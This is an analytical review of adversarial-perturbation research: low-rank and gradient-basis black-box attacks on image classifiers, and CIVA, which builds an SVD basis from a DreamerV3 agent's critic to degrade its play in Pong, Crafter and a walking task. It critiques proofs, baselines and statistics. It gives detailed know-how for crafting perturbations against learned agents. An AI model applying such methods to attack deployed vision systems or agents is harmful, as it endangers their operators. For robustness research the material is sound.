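The comparison with Trans-FGM is fairer because both attacks use the same reference model and make changes of similar length. It suggests that choosing directions by SVD helps.

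### Are adversarial perturbations low-rank?

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that perturbations inherently occupy few dimensions. Their proof starts from a first-order approximation of the classifier at one image. Let $w$ be the gradient of the runner-up class's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two scores. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap is

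$$\delta^* = \frac{\Delta}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

This is a linear combination of two rows of the Jacobian of the class scores. The Jacobian has one row per class, so with 1,000 classes $\delta^*$ lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixel values. The same holds for the gradient at each step of an iterative attack.

The algebra is correct, but the proof does not give a black-box attacker the search space it needs, one that works for many images. The Jacobian changes from image to image, and from step to step unless the classifier stays linear. In the earlier hypothetical moving-ball game, a policy with two actions might have a gradient confined to a single direction in each frame. As the ball moves through thousands of positions, those directions together span thousands of dimensions. A per-pixel budget causes another problem because PGD takes the sign of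 the gradient, and the resulting pattern generally lies outside the Jacobian's row space.

The experimental check has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues treat each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix and examine its singular values. When they kept only the largest 20% of the singular values in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the median $\ell_2$ length rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. But this tests the rank of each perturbation, not the number of dimensions that a collection of perturbations spans. Perturbations that each change one pixel have rank 1, but together they span the whole space. Even a single 224 × 224 channel restricted to 45 singular values has about 18,000 free parameters, compared with 50,176 without the restriction.

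Liu and colleagues' attack is more convincing than the proof. They compute gradients of a reference model on 9,000 images, emphasise the parts that an explanation method marks as important, and train an autoencoder on the result. The attacker then draws short random vectors and uses the decoder to turn them into directions for an existing black-box attack. Because the decoder is nonlinear, its outputs are not weighted sums of fixed patterns, so this is not strictly a subspace attack.

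The table gives the median perturbation length for three attacks, with and without the decoder. CUB-200 is a dataset of bird photographs. The first and third attacks use only the classifier's predicted labels, and Bandits uses its scores.

| Attack and victim | Original attack | With the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| HSJA, vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| HSJA, ResNet-50, CUB-200 | 2.64 | 0.82 |
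| HSJA, ResNet-34, car photographs | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Bandits, CUB-200 | 11.18 | 2.73 |
| Bandits, ImageNet | 10.55 | 4.00 |
| Sign-Opt, vision transformer, ImageNet | 5.57 | 1.71 |

The gains vary a lot between victims and are largest on the bird photographs, where HSJA with the decoder needed fewer than 1,000 queries to reach a result that took the original attack about 10,000. Reference images unrelated to the victim's task, such as faces or cars for a bird classifier, still gave a useful decoder, although more varied images worked better.

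In the same framework, ordinary PCA of the gradients did about as well as the original attack and much worse than the autoencoder. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that gradients have a nonlinear structure. However, their PCA used 9,000 gradients to find 9,024 components. After centring, 9,000 gradients span at most 8,999 directions, so the procedure kept all of them instead of selecting the most important. *QEBA* used about 31 times as many gradients and improved on HSJA. The poor result may therefore be due more to the small sample than to PCA itself.

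The experiments also don't compare the decoder with cosine waves or smooth interpolation. The decoder enlarges a small array through convolutions, which probably makes its outputs fairly smooth. Smoothness alone helped HSJA in *QEBA*, so it could explain some of the decoder's gain.

### Four pixels

An image with four pixels in a row shows why these comparisons give different results. Suppose that across the attacker's images, pixels 1 and 2 vary strongly and always together, pixel 3 varies weakly and independently, and pixel 4 never changes. The first principal component of the images is then $(1, 1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The lowest-frequency DCT vector is constant, $(1, 1, 1, 1)/2$.

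The victim reacts mainly to pixel 3 if its gradient is $g_A = (0.1, 0.1, 1, 0)$, and mainly to pixels 1 and 2 if it is $g_B = (1, 1, 0.1, 0)$. The principal component captures $(0.2/\sqrt{2})^2/1.02 = 2.0\%$ of $g_A$.

| Pattern | Share of $g_A$ | Share of $g_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component of the images | 2.0% | 99.5% |
| Constant wave | 35.3% | 54.9% |
| Gradient $g_A$, scaled to length 1 | 100% | 4.4% |
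| Random direction, on average | 25% | 25% |

The images are the same in both columns, so the attacker cannot tell from image statistics which case it faces. PCA is almost perfect for $g_B$ and much worse than a random direction for $g_A$. The constant wave is never the best choice here but is better than random in both cases. The outcome depends on how well the pattern lines up with the victim's current gradient, and the method that produced the pattern matters only through its effect on that alignment.

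The gradient basis completely captures the gradient that produced it but captures the other one poorly. An attacker who had both gradients could capture both completely by keeping two patterns. The best single pattern for the two scaled gradients captures 60.5% of each. If the attacker subtracts their average first, as PCA normally does, the only remaining direction captures 39.5% of each.

### When a gradient basis goes stale

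A basis built from the victim's gradients can lose its alignment with the victim's sensitive directions if the owner retrains the victim, or if the attack leads the victim to images unlike those that supplied the gradients. In Korkmaz's Pong agent, for example, the leading sensitive direction changed almost completely under attack. Yan et al. and Zhou et al. reduce this problem by recomputing their patterns during the attack, whereas *QEBA* keeps its gradient components fixed.

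Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a classifier on images with universal perturbations and then computed a new perturbation for it. The new perturbation still fooled the retrained classifier on 76% of images, down from 94% for the original perturbation on the original classifier. They did not report how well the original perturbation worked on the retrained classifier.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of a stale basis. They gave EigenBA an exact copy of a CIFAR-10 victim as its reference model, then set a growing fraction of the copy's weights to zero. Accuracy here means the copy's accuracy after retraining only its final classification layer.

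| Reference model | Its accuracy | Mean queries | Perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 89% | 88 | 0.45 |
| 80% of weights kept | 78% | 130 | 0.46 |
| 70% kept | 69% | 195 | 0.56 |
| 60% kept | 35% | 382 | 0.76 |
| 50% kept | 28% | 700 | 0.95 |
| SimBA-DCT, no reference model | – | 440 | 0.58 |

With 70% of its weights kept, the damaged copy still gave a better basis than cosine waves. With 60%, EigenBA used slightly fewer queries than SimBA-DCT but needed perturbations about a third larger, and with 50% it needed both more queries and larger perturbations. Deleting weights at random is a crude substitute for retraining, which changes a network more selectively, so these results do not show how much retraining a gradient basis would withstand.

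## CIVA: a basis from the critic of a world-model agent

CIVA applies the idea of a gradient basis to agents that act from images. Wang and colleagues build the basis's 32 patterns from the critic of the agent they attack, so they need no reference model. They compute the basis once, before the attack, and then search within it at every frame.

### How DreamerV3 turns images into actions

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced the victim, DreamerV3. It is a world-model agent, which means that it learns to predict the consequences of its actions and trains its policy on sequences that it imagines. At each step it updates a memory $h_t$ and then combines this with the new image to get a summary $z_t$:

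$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action, and $\sim$ means that DreamerV3 draws $z_t$ at random from a distribution that depends on the memory and the image. The policy and the critic receive only the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, not the image. During play, DreamerV3 samples its action from the policy without planning ahead.

An altered image therefore affects the current action only through $z_t$. At the next step it also enters the memory, so it can influence actions after the attacker has stopped. Wang and colleagues argue that the memory dilutes perturbations that change sharply from frame to frame, and that an attacker should push steadily in one direction. Their evidence for dilution is indirect. Attacks that treat each frame separately did less damage in their experiments, but they did not measure how the memory responds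 to a single altered image.

### Collecting perturbations and extracting the basis

The first stage takes place on a clean run of the game. After 200 steps, which give the memory time to settle, the attacker runs PGD on each of 600 frames to lower the critic's estimate. DreamerV3's critic outputs probabilities $p_k$ for a series of possible returns, called bins, whose spacing grows exponentially. CIVA minimises the average bin number,

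$$v(o) = \sum_k k \, p_k(o),$$

and uses the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\!\left(\delta - \eta \, \frac{\nabla v(o_t+\delta)}{\mathrm{rms}(\nabla v(o_t+\delta))}\right).$$

Here $\Pi$ clips to the budget and the valid pixel range, and rms is the root mean square of the gradient's entries. The budget is 24 brightness levels, the step size $\eta$ is a quarter of that, and the attack takes eight steps per frame. Unlike ordinary PGD, which moves every pixel value by the same amount, this version moves pixels with larger gradients further.

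Using the bin number instead of the return keeps the step sizes comparable between games with different reward scales. Wang and colleagues justify the substitution by showing that both quantities fall whenever probability shifts towards lower bins. However, a lower average bin number does not always mean a lower expected return. Suppose three neighbouring bins represent returns of 0, 1.7 and 6.4, and the critic puts all its probability on the middle one. If a perturbation moves 60% of the probability to the lowest bin and 40% to the highest, the average bin number falls by 0.2 but the expected return rises from 1.7 to about 2.6. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

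The attacker then stacks the 600 perturbations as the rows of a matrix $\Delta$ and computes its SVD:

$$\Delta = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad B = \text{the first 32 columns of } V .$$

Each row is the final perturbation after eight steps and clipping, although Wang and colleagues sometimes describe the rows as gradients. CIVA does not subtract the average perturbation before computing the basis, so a pattern that works on nearly every frame stays in the basis.

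### Attacking with 32 numbers per frame

In the second stage the attacker plays a fresh episode and searches only for the 32 weights $\alpha$, with $\delta = B\alpha$. Each of the eight steps per frame computes the full pixel gradient $g$ of $v$, multiplies it by $B^\top$, and moves the weights:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta \, \frac{B^\top g}{\mathrm{rms}(B^\top g)} .$$

The attacker then clips the perturbation and projects it back onto the basis. The search starts from the previous frame's weights, $\alpha_{t-1}$, and ends at some $\alpha_t^\star$. A moving average gives the weights that the attacker actually uses:

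$$\alpha_t = 0.75\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.25\,\alpha_t^\star .$$

Wang and colleagues explain the average as a filter that removes fast jitter. Because each search starts from $\alpha_{t-1}$, it has a simpler description. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1} = 0.25\,(\alpha_t^\star - \alpha_{t-1}),$$

so the average shortens each frame's move to a quarter. Without it the attack would still carry its weights over from frame to frame, and would not become a series of independent attacks, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

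The settings also limit how fast the perturbation can change. One step moves the weights by a distance of $6\sqrt{32} \approx 34$ levels. The patterns have length 1, so the whole perturbation moves by the same distance, spread over 12,288 pixel values, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.31 levels per value. Eight steps add up to at most 2.45 levels, and the moving average reduces this to 0.61.

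On the simulated walking robot, the measured average change between frames was 0.646 levels with the moving average and 1.75 without it. The first figure is slightly above the calculated limit, perhaps because clipping to the valid pixel range affects different pixels as the picture changes. CIVA is thus smooth over time largely because its steps are short. With the same step size, full-pixel PGD moves the pixels by 6 levels per step, about 20 times as far as CIVA does.

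Starting from no perturbation, CIVA needs at least ten frames to reach a typical change of 6 levels per pixel value. Its objective depends only on the current frame, so it does not reward a perturbation for the harm it will do later. Any persistence in the attack comes from carrying the weights forward from one frame to the next.

### Results on three tasks

Wang and colleagues trained a separate DreamerV3 agent for each of three tasks: walker walk, in which a simulated robot has to walk; Pong; and Crafter, a survival game in which the agent earns reward by unlocking achievements. They compared CIVA with five other attacks at the same pixel budget:

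- **MAD** is the variant by Zhang and colleagues that pushes the action probabilities as far as possible from their original values.
- **UAP-RL** adds one fixed pattern to every frame.
- **PA-AD** chooses which way to change the victim's action and then looks for pixels that produce the change.
- **Illusory** tries to lower the value of the action while keeping the altered image close to a plausible one.
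- **DAPGD** resembles MAD but uses a different measure of the distance between action probabilities.

The table gives the mean episode reward, with the percentage drop in brackets.

| Attack | Walker walk | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952.25 | 21 | 10.10 |
| MAD | 934.71 (1.84%) | 7 (66.67%) | 8.10 (19.80%) |
| UAP-RL | 730.86 (23.25%) | 18 (14.29%) | 7.10 (29.70%) |
| PA-AD | 786.75 (17.38%) | 17 (19.05%) | 8.10 (19.80%) |
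| Illusory | 795.13 (16.50%) | 16 (23.81%) | 8.10 (19.80%) |
| DAPGD | 773.33 (18.79%) | 19 (9.52%) | 9.10 (9.90%) |
| CIVA | 703.97 (26.07%) | 3 (85.71%) | 7.10 (29.70%) |

The agent earns the lowest reward under CIVA on walker walk and Pong, and CIVA ties with the fixed pattern on Crafter. The percentage drops cover the whole 1,000-step episode, including the 200 steps before the attacks start. If the walking robot earns its reward at an even rate, CIVA removed about 33% of the reward available after the attack began.

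In Pong, the percentage exaggerates the damage in one respect, because the worst possible score is −21, not 0. A fall from 21 to 3 covers 43% of the full range, and the attacked agent still outscored its opponent on average.

### Five episodes and no spread

Each figure is supposed to be the mean of five episodes with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues give no standard deviations, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. On walker walk, CIVA leads the fixed pattern by 27 points, which would be less than two standard errors if the standard deviation between episodes were more than about 21 points. Its 183-point lead over the version with a random basis would stay above two standard errors up to a standard deviation of about 144.

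Other studies have used many more episodes. The tests of PA-AD on Atari games used 1,000 episodes per score, and *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on four Dreamer-family agents, averages 20 runs.

The Pong and Crafter figures also look odd for means over five seeds. Every Pong mean is a whole number, but the mean of five whole-number scores is whole only about one time in five. If the six attacks were independent, all six means would be whole by chance about once in 16,000 cases. Identical scores for all five seeds would explain this, but they are unlikely because the Pong environment repeats some of the agent's actions at random.

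Every mean in Crafter ends in .10, although Wang and colleagues describe the return as a whole-number count. The mean of five whole numbers is a multiple of 0.2, so it cannot be 10.10. Small fractional rewards could produce the .10 in one episode, but are very unlikely to produce it in seven means. The figures may come from single episodes or some other summary, but this can't be checked without the scores for each seed.

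### One fixed pattern for every frame

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and colleagues, 2021) introduces UAP-RL, which adapts the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues from classifiers to agents. The attacker records one episode, copies the victim's value network, and keeps only the frames on which the choice of action matters most. They then run the classifier procedure with the preferred action in place of the predicted class, and stop once the perturbation changes the action on 95% of the recorded frames. During play, the attacker only adds the stored perturbation.

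Tekgul and colleagues tested this on agents that receive four stacked frames. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.01, their pattern reduced a DQN's score in Pong from 21 to −21. When they forced the pattern to be the same in all four frames, the score was −19.8. A static pattern can therefore defeat a Pong agent with about a ninth of CIVA's budget, although Wang and colleagues attribute UAP-RL's weak result in Pong to its static pattern. The result may instead be weak because DreamerV3 is a harder target than a DQN, or because the attacker did not optimise the pattern well enough.

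For robots, whose actions are continuous, Tekgul and colleagues compute the pattern from the victim's critic, aiming to lower the estimated value of the recorded observations by some margin. Like Zhang and colleagues, they warn that a lower value does not necessarily make the agent choose a worse action.

Wang and colleagues describe UAP-RL differently in their appendix, where the attacker maximises the change in the policy's action probabilities, averaged over the recorded frames. If their code follows this description, the comparison on walker walk does not include a fixed pattern computed from the critic. Such a pattern would test whether CIVA benefits from adapting to each frame or simply from using the critic. UAP-RL's fixed pattern already came within three percentage points of CIVA on walker walk and matched it on Crafter.

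Steady perturbations may also be harder to defend against. Tekgul and colleagues tested Visual Foresight, a defence that predicts each frame from earlier frames and replaces the agent's action when the prediction and the observation differ. In Pong with a budget of 0.01, the defended agent scored 21 against the one-step gradient attack but 0.7 and 0.4 against the two fixed patterns. CIVA's slowly changing perturbations might have a similar advantage, but Wang and colleagues did not test any defence.

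### PA-AD and the description in CIVA's appendix

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, designed PA-AD to plan ahead without having to learn directly in pixel space. It divides the attack between two components. The "director" is a network that learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the victim's action probabilities. The "actor" is an optimisation procedure, with no learning, that finds the pixels. Given the director's chosen direction $d$, the actor solves

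$$\max_{\delta} \; \|\pi(o_t+\delta) - \pi(o_t)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(o_t+\delta) - \pi(o_t) \;\text{ pointing along } d,\;\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

PA-AD also makes the search smaller, but it restricts the victim's outputs instead of the pixels. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses a direction with at most 18 entries, while the actor can still change every pixel. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, paired with an actor that solves its problem exactly, gives the strongest possible attack within the budget. CIVA has no such guarantee, because it restricts the pixels and does not plan.

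In Pong, the division let PA-AD reduce a DQN's score from 21 to −21 with a budget of 0.0002, one twentieth of a brightness level. SA-RL, whose attacking network outputs the perturbation directly, left the score at 20 after the same number of training steps.

In CIVA's appendix, Wang and colleagues describe PA-AD as a learned policy that maps the image $o_t$ to the perturbation $\delta_t$ and trains on the negative of the victim's reward. This description omits PA-AD's director and its separate search for the pixel perturbation. It matches the end-to-end design of SA-RL, which PA-AD was meant to improve on. If the experiments used the method in the appendix, the 17.38% drop on walker walk did not come from PA-AD.

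On walker walk, the "PA-AD" perturbation changed by an average of 19.97 levels from one frame to the next, compared with 24 for independent random noise that sets every pixel value to $+24$ or $-24$. Such large changes are consistent with a poorly trained end-to-end attacker, but the real PA-AD could also produce them if its director switched targets often.

### The starting point of two other baselines

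The appendix raises a similar doubt about MAD and DAPGD. Both maximise a distance between the action probabilities for the clean image and those for the altered one. DAPGD uses the Bhattacharyya distance,

$$-\ln \sum_a \sqrt{\pi(a \mid o_t)\,\pi(a \mid o_t+\delta)} ,$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they overlap less. Like the distance in MAD, this one has a zero gradient at $\delta = 0$. Zhang and colleagues therefore start MAD from random noise, and so do Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, with DAPGD.

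As printed, Wang and colleagues' algorithms start both attacks from $\delta = 0$, so neither attack would ever change the image. Both clearly did in the experiments, so something must have started the search, perhaps rounding errors or the random draw of $z_t$. Still, an arbitrary first step could have weakened the attacks.

Duan and colleagues also designed DAPGD for a very different setting. Their victims were simulated cars that navigate by lidar and other sensors, without camera images. Duan and colleagues ran the attack for 50 or 100 steps per observation, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that an online attacker has time for only a few.

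*WMAttack* (2026) automates the search for good settings in attacks on world-model agents, using results from other tasks and feedback from earlier trials. Wang and colleagues do not describe any tuning of the five baselines, so tuning them might narrow CIVA's lead.

### What the ablations isolate

Wang and colleagues changed parts of CIVA in turn on the walker walk task. The table includes Action-KL, which measures how far the attack moves the action probabilities, and the structural similarity (SSIM) between clean and altered images, which is 1 if the two are identical.

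| Version | Reward drop | Action-KL | Change between frames | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIVA | 26.07% | 1.130 | 0.646 | 0.710 |
| No moving average | 26.84% | 0.798 | 1.750 | 0.675 |
| All pixels, no moving average | 12.61% | 0.730 | 3.235 | 0.908 |
| Random basis | 6.90% | 0.058 | 0.844 | 0.612 |
| Reward predictor in place of critic | 4.84% | 1.054 | 0.542 | 0.833 |

The comparison with a random basis is the strongest evidence that CIVA's patterns matter. The random-basis attack used the same number of dimensions, objective and smoothing, and it altered the images more than the critic's basis did, as measured by SSIM. Yet it hardly changed the agent's actions. The critic's patterns may line up better with the victim's gradient than random patterns do, and they may also be smoother, since random patterns look like fine noise. The experiment does not separate the effects of these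 two differences. Testing a basis of low-frequency cosine waves would help to do so, because such a basis is smooth but contains no information about the victim.

Besides lacking the moving average, the full-pixel version may have used less of the perturbation budget. Its SSIM of 0.908, compared with CIVA's 0.710, suggests that it changed the images much less. Dividing the gradient by its root-mean-square size concentrates each step on the pixels with the largest gradients and may barely change many others. A version that used the sign of the gradient would change every pixel value by the same amount and might do more damage. The result does not establish that searching over all pixels is weak against DreamerV3, and it contradicts the claim that such a search has to be more visible.

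The last version replaces the critic with DreamerV3's reward predictor, which estimates only the current step's reward. It changed the action probabilities almost as much as the full attack did but reduced the agent's reward only slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the small loss to the immediate reward being a poor guide to the return. Their explanation seems plausible, but this version uses the reward predictor both to build the basis and to search inside it. Testing the basis alone would require keeping the critic as the search objective and changing only the basis patterns.

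Using the critic to guide the attack works here, whereas minimising $V$ barely reduced the reward for the walking robot of Zhang and colleagues. In DreamerV3, the critic and the policy share the input $(h_t, z_t)$, so a perturbation that makes this input look like a bad situation to the critic may also lead the policy to act as if it were in that situation.

### The claim about PCA and DCT bases

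Wang and colleagues argue that the critic's basis is better because PCA captures how images vary, not what affects the critic. No version of CIVA uses principal components or cosine waves, so they have no experiment comparing the bases.

The argument is sound in general, but the two kinds of direction may overlap in DreamerV3. It learns $z_t$ largely by reconstructing its images, and Hafner and colleagues found that its performance depends mainly on this reconstruction. Leading principal components account for most of the variation among images, so a network that reconstructs images well has to respond to them. The critic might still not use that information, but perturbations from a PCA basis would probably change $z_t$ more effectively in DreamerV3 than in a network that learns only from reward, which makes the missing comparison more important.

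### Why 32 directions might be enough

Wang and colleagues report that the 32 largest singular values account for more than 95% of the squared length of the 600 perturbations on every task. They also say that reaching 95% takes between 28 and 40 directions, depending on the task. If any task needs more than 32, the first statement is false for that task.

The measurement is informative even if the exact figure is uncertain, because reaching 95% with 600 unrelated perturbations would take most of their 600 possible directions. But it covers only the perturbations used to build the basis. Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the perturbations, or of the critic's gradient, the basis captures in a new episode or during an attack. The basis could become outdated during an attack, as a leading direction did in Korkmaz's Pong agent.

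Their theoretical explanation starts from the chain rule. Let $s$ be the agent's internal state, with $d_s$ entries, and let $J(o)$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each pixel value on each entry. The critic's gradient with respect to the pixels is then

$$g = J(o)^\top \nabla_s v ,$$

which lies in a space of at most $d_s$ dimensions. Wang and colleagues conclude that $d_s$ determines the rank of $\Delta$, and say that the 32 directions match DreamerV3's latent dimension.

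This argument has the same gap as the low-rank proof by Liu and colleagues. The space depends on the image, so 600 gradients can span 600 dimensions even if the internal state has a single entry. Wang and colleagues add that $J$ changes smoothly, so neighbouring frames have similar gradients. That makes a low rank more plausible, but frames far apart can still have different gradients. The repeated movements of a walking robot and the fixed layout of Pong may explain the measurement better than the size of the internal state does.

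The stated dimension also does not match the published design. Hafner and colleagues list between 1,024 and 12,288 units for $h_t$ alone, depending on model size, with 8,192 in their default for Atari and 1,024 in their smaller model for visual control. In the largest model, $h_t$ has as many units as the image has pixel values, so $d_s$ would impose no limit. For the gradient at a single frame, the size of $z_t$ matters instead, since the current image does not affect $h_t$. But $z_t$ consists of several variables with 16 to 96 possible codes each, so it too has more than 32 entries.

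### The bound on lost attack strength

A second argument concerns what the attacker gives up by staying inside the basis. Let $\delta^\star$ be the best full-pixel perturbation and $\delta_r^\star$ its projection onto the basis. If the gradient of $v$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

$$v(o+\delta_r^\star) - v(o+\delta^\star) \;\le\; \nabla v(o+\delta^\star)^\top(\delta_r^\star - \delta^\star) + \frac{L}{2}\,\|\delta_r^\star - \delta^\star\|_2^2 .$$

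Wang and colleagues drop the first term, arguing that it vanishes for pixels at the limit of the budget. The rest is quadratic in the projection error, so a small error would have almost no effect.

At the best perturbation, the gradient is zero for pixels that can still move in either direction, because otherwise moving them would lower $v$ further, but it is usually nonzero for pixels already at the budget's limit. Suppose an image has two pixels, $v$ is linear with gradient $(1, 0.5)$, and the budget is 1 per pixel. The best perturbation is $(-1, -1)$, which lowers $v$ by 1.5. If the basis contains only the first pixel, the projection is $(-1, 0)$, which lowers $v$ by 1. The attacker loses a third of the effect, but the shortened bound gives a loss of zero because $L = 0$ for a linear function.

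The loss from the restriction is therefore generally proportional to the projection error rather than to its square. The loss could still be small for CIVA on DreamerV3, but Wang and colleagues would have to measure it.

They also claim that every set of weights inside the basis is effective against the critic, and that smoothing the weights should therefore not weaken the attack. The first claim cannot be true, because the basis contains $-\delta$ for every $\delta$ it contains. If a small perturbation lowers the critic's estimate in proportion to its size, the opposite one raises it. The moving average probably has little effect in the ablation because good weights change slowly from frame to frame, so an average that lags behind is still close to them.

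### The tenfold speed-up

CIVA's reported time per frame is about a tenth of full-pixel PGD's, although each of CIVA's eight steps needs the same pixel gradient as a full-pixel PGD step.

Several things could account for the difference. The full-pixel version might have used more steps, since Wang and colleagues do not say how many it used. The two programs might compute the gradient differently, or the timing might include the one-off compilation that their software, JAX, performs when a function first runs. Times in milliseconds would help to distinguish these possibilities, but they give none.

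It is also unclear how much speed an attacker needs. On the hardware that Tekgul and colleagues used, a one-step gradient attack on a DQN took 1.3 milliseconds, and adding a stored pattern took 0.027. Eight gradient steps would take about 10 milliseconds, and their Pong agent received a new observation every 67. Even full-pixel PGD could therefore finish in time against a small policy, though DreamerV3 is a much larger network.

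### Stated limitations and newer attacks

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CIVA needs access to the critic's gradients and clean runs of the victim, and that the attacker may have to recompute the basis if the environment changes. They tested one kind of agent on three tasks and left other world models, higher resolutions, black-box versions and defences to future work. They do not list the small number of episodes or the absence of PCA and DCT bases as limitations. One search of arXiv and one of the web found no reply to CIVA or independent replication.

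Other work from 2026 targets the memory of a world model more directly. *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (2026) adds a loss over several frames, so that the search accounts for later decisions. The attacks in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) move the encoder's output towards its output for a different situation, so the agent plans from the wrong state. Either objective could replace the critic in CIVA's first stage. The SVD would then give a basis of patterns that disturb the agent's internal state, whether or not they lower the critic's estimate.
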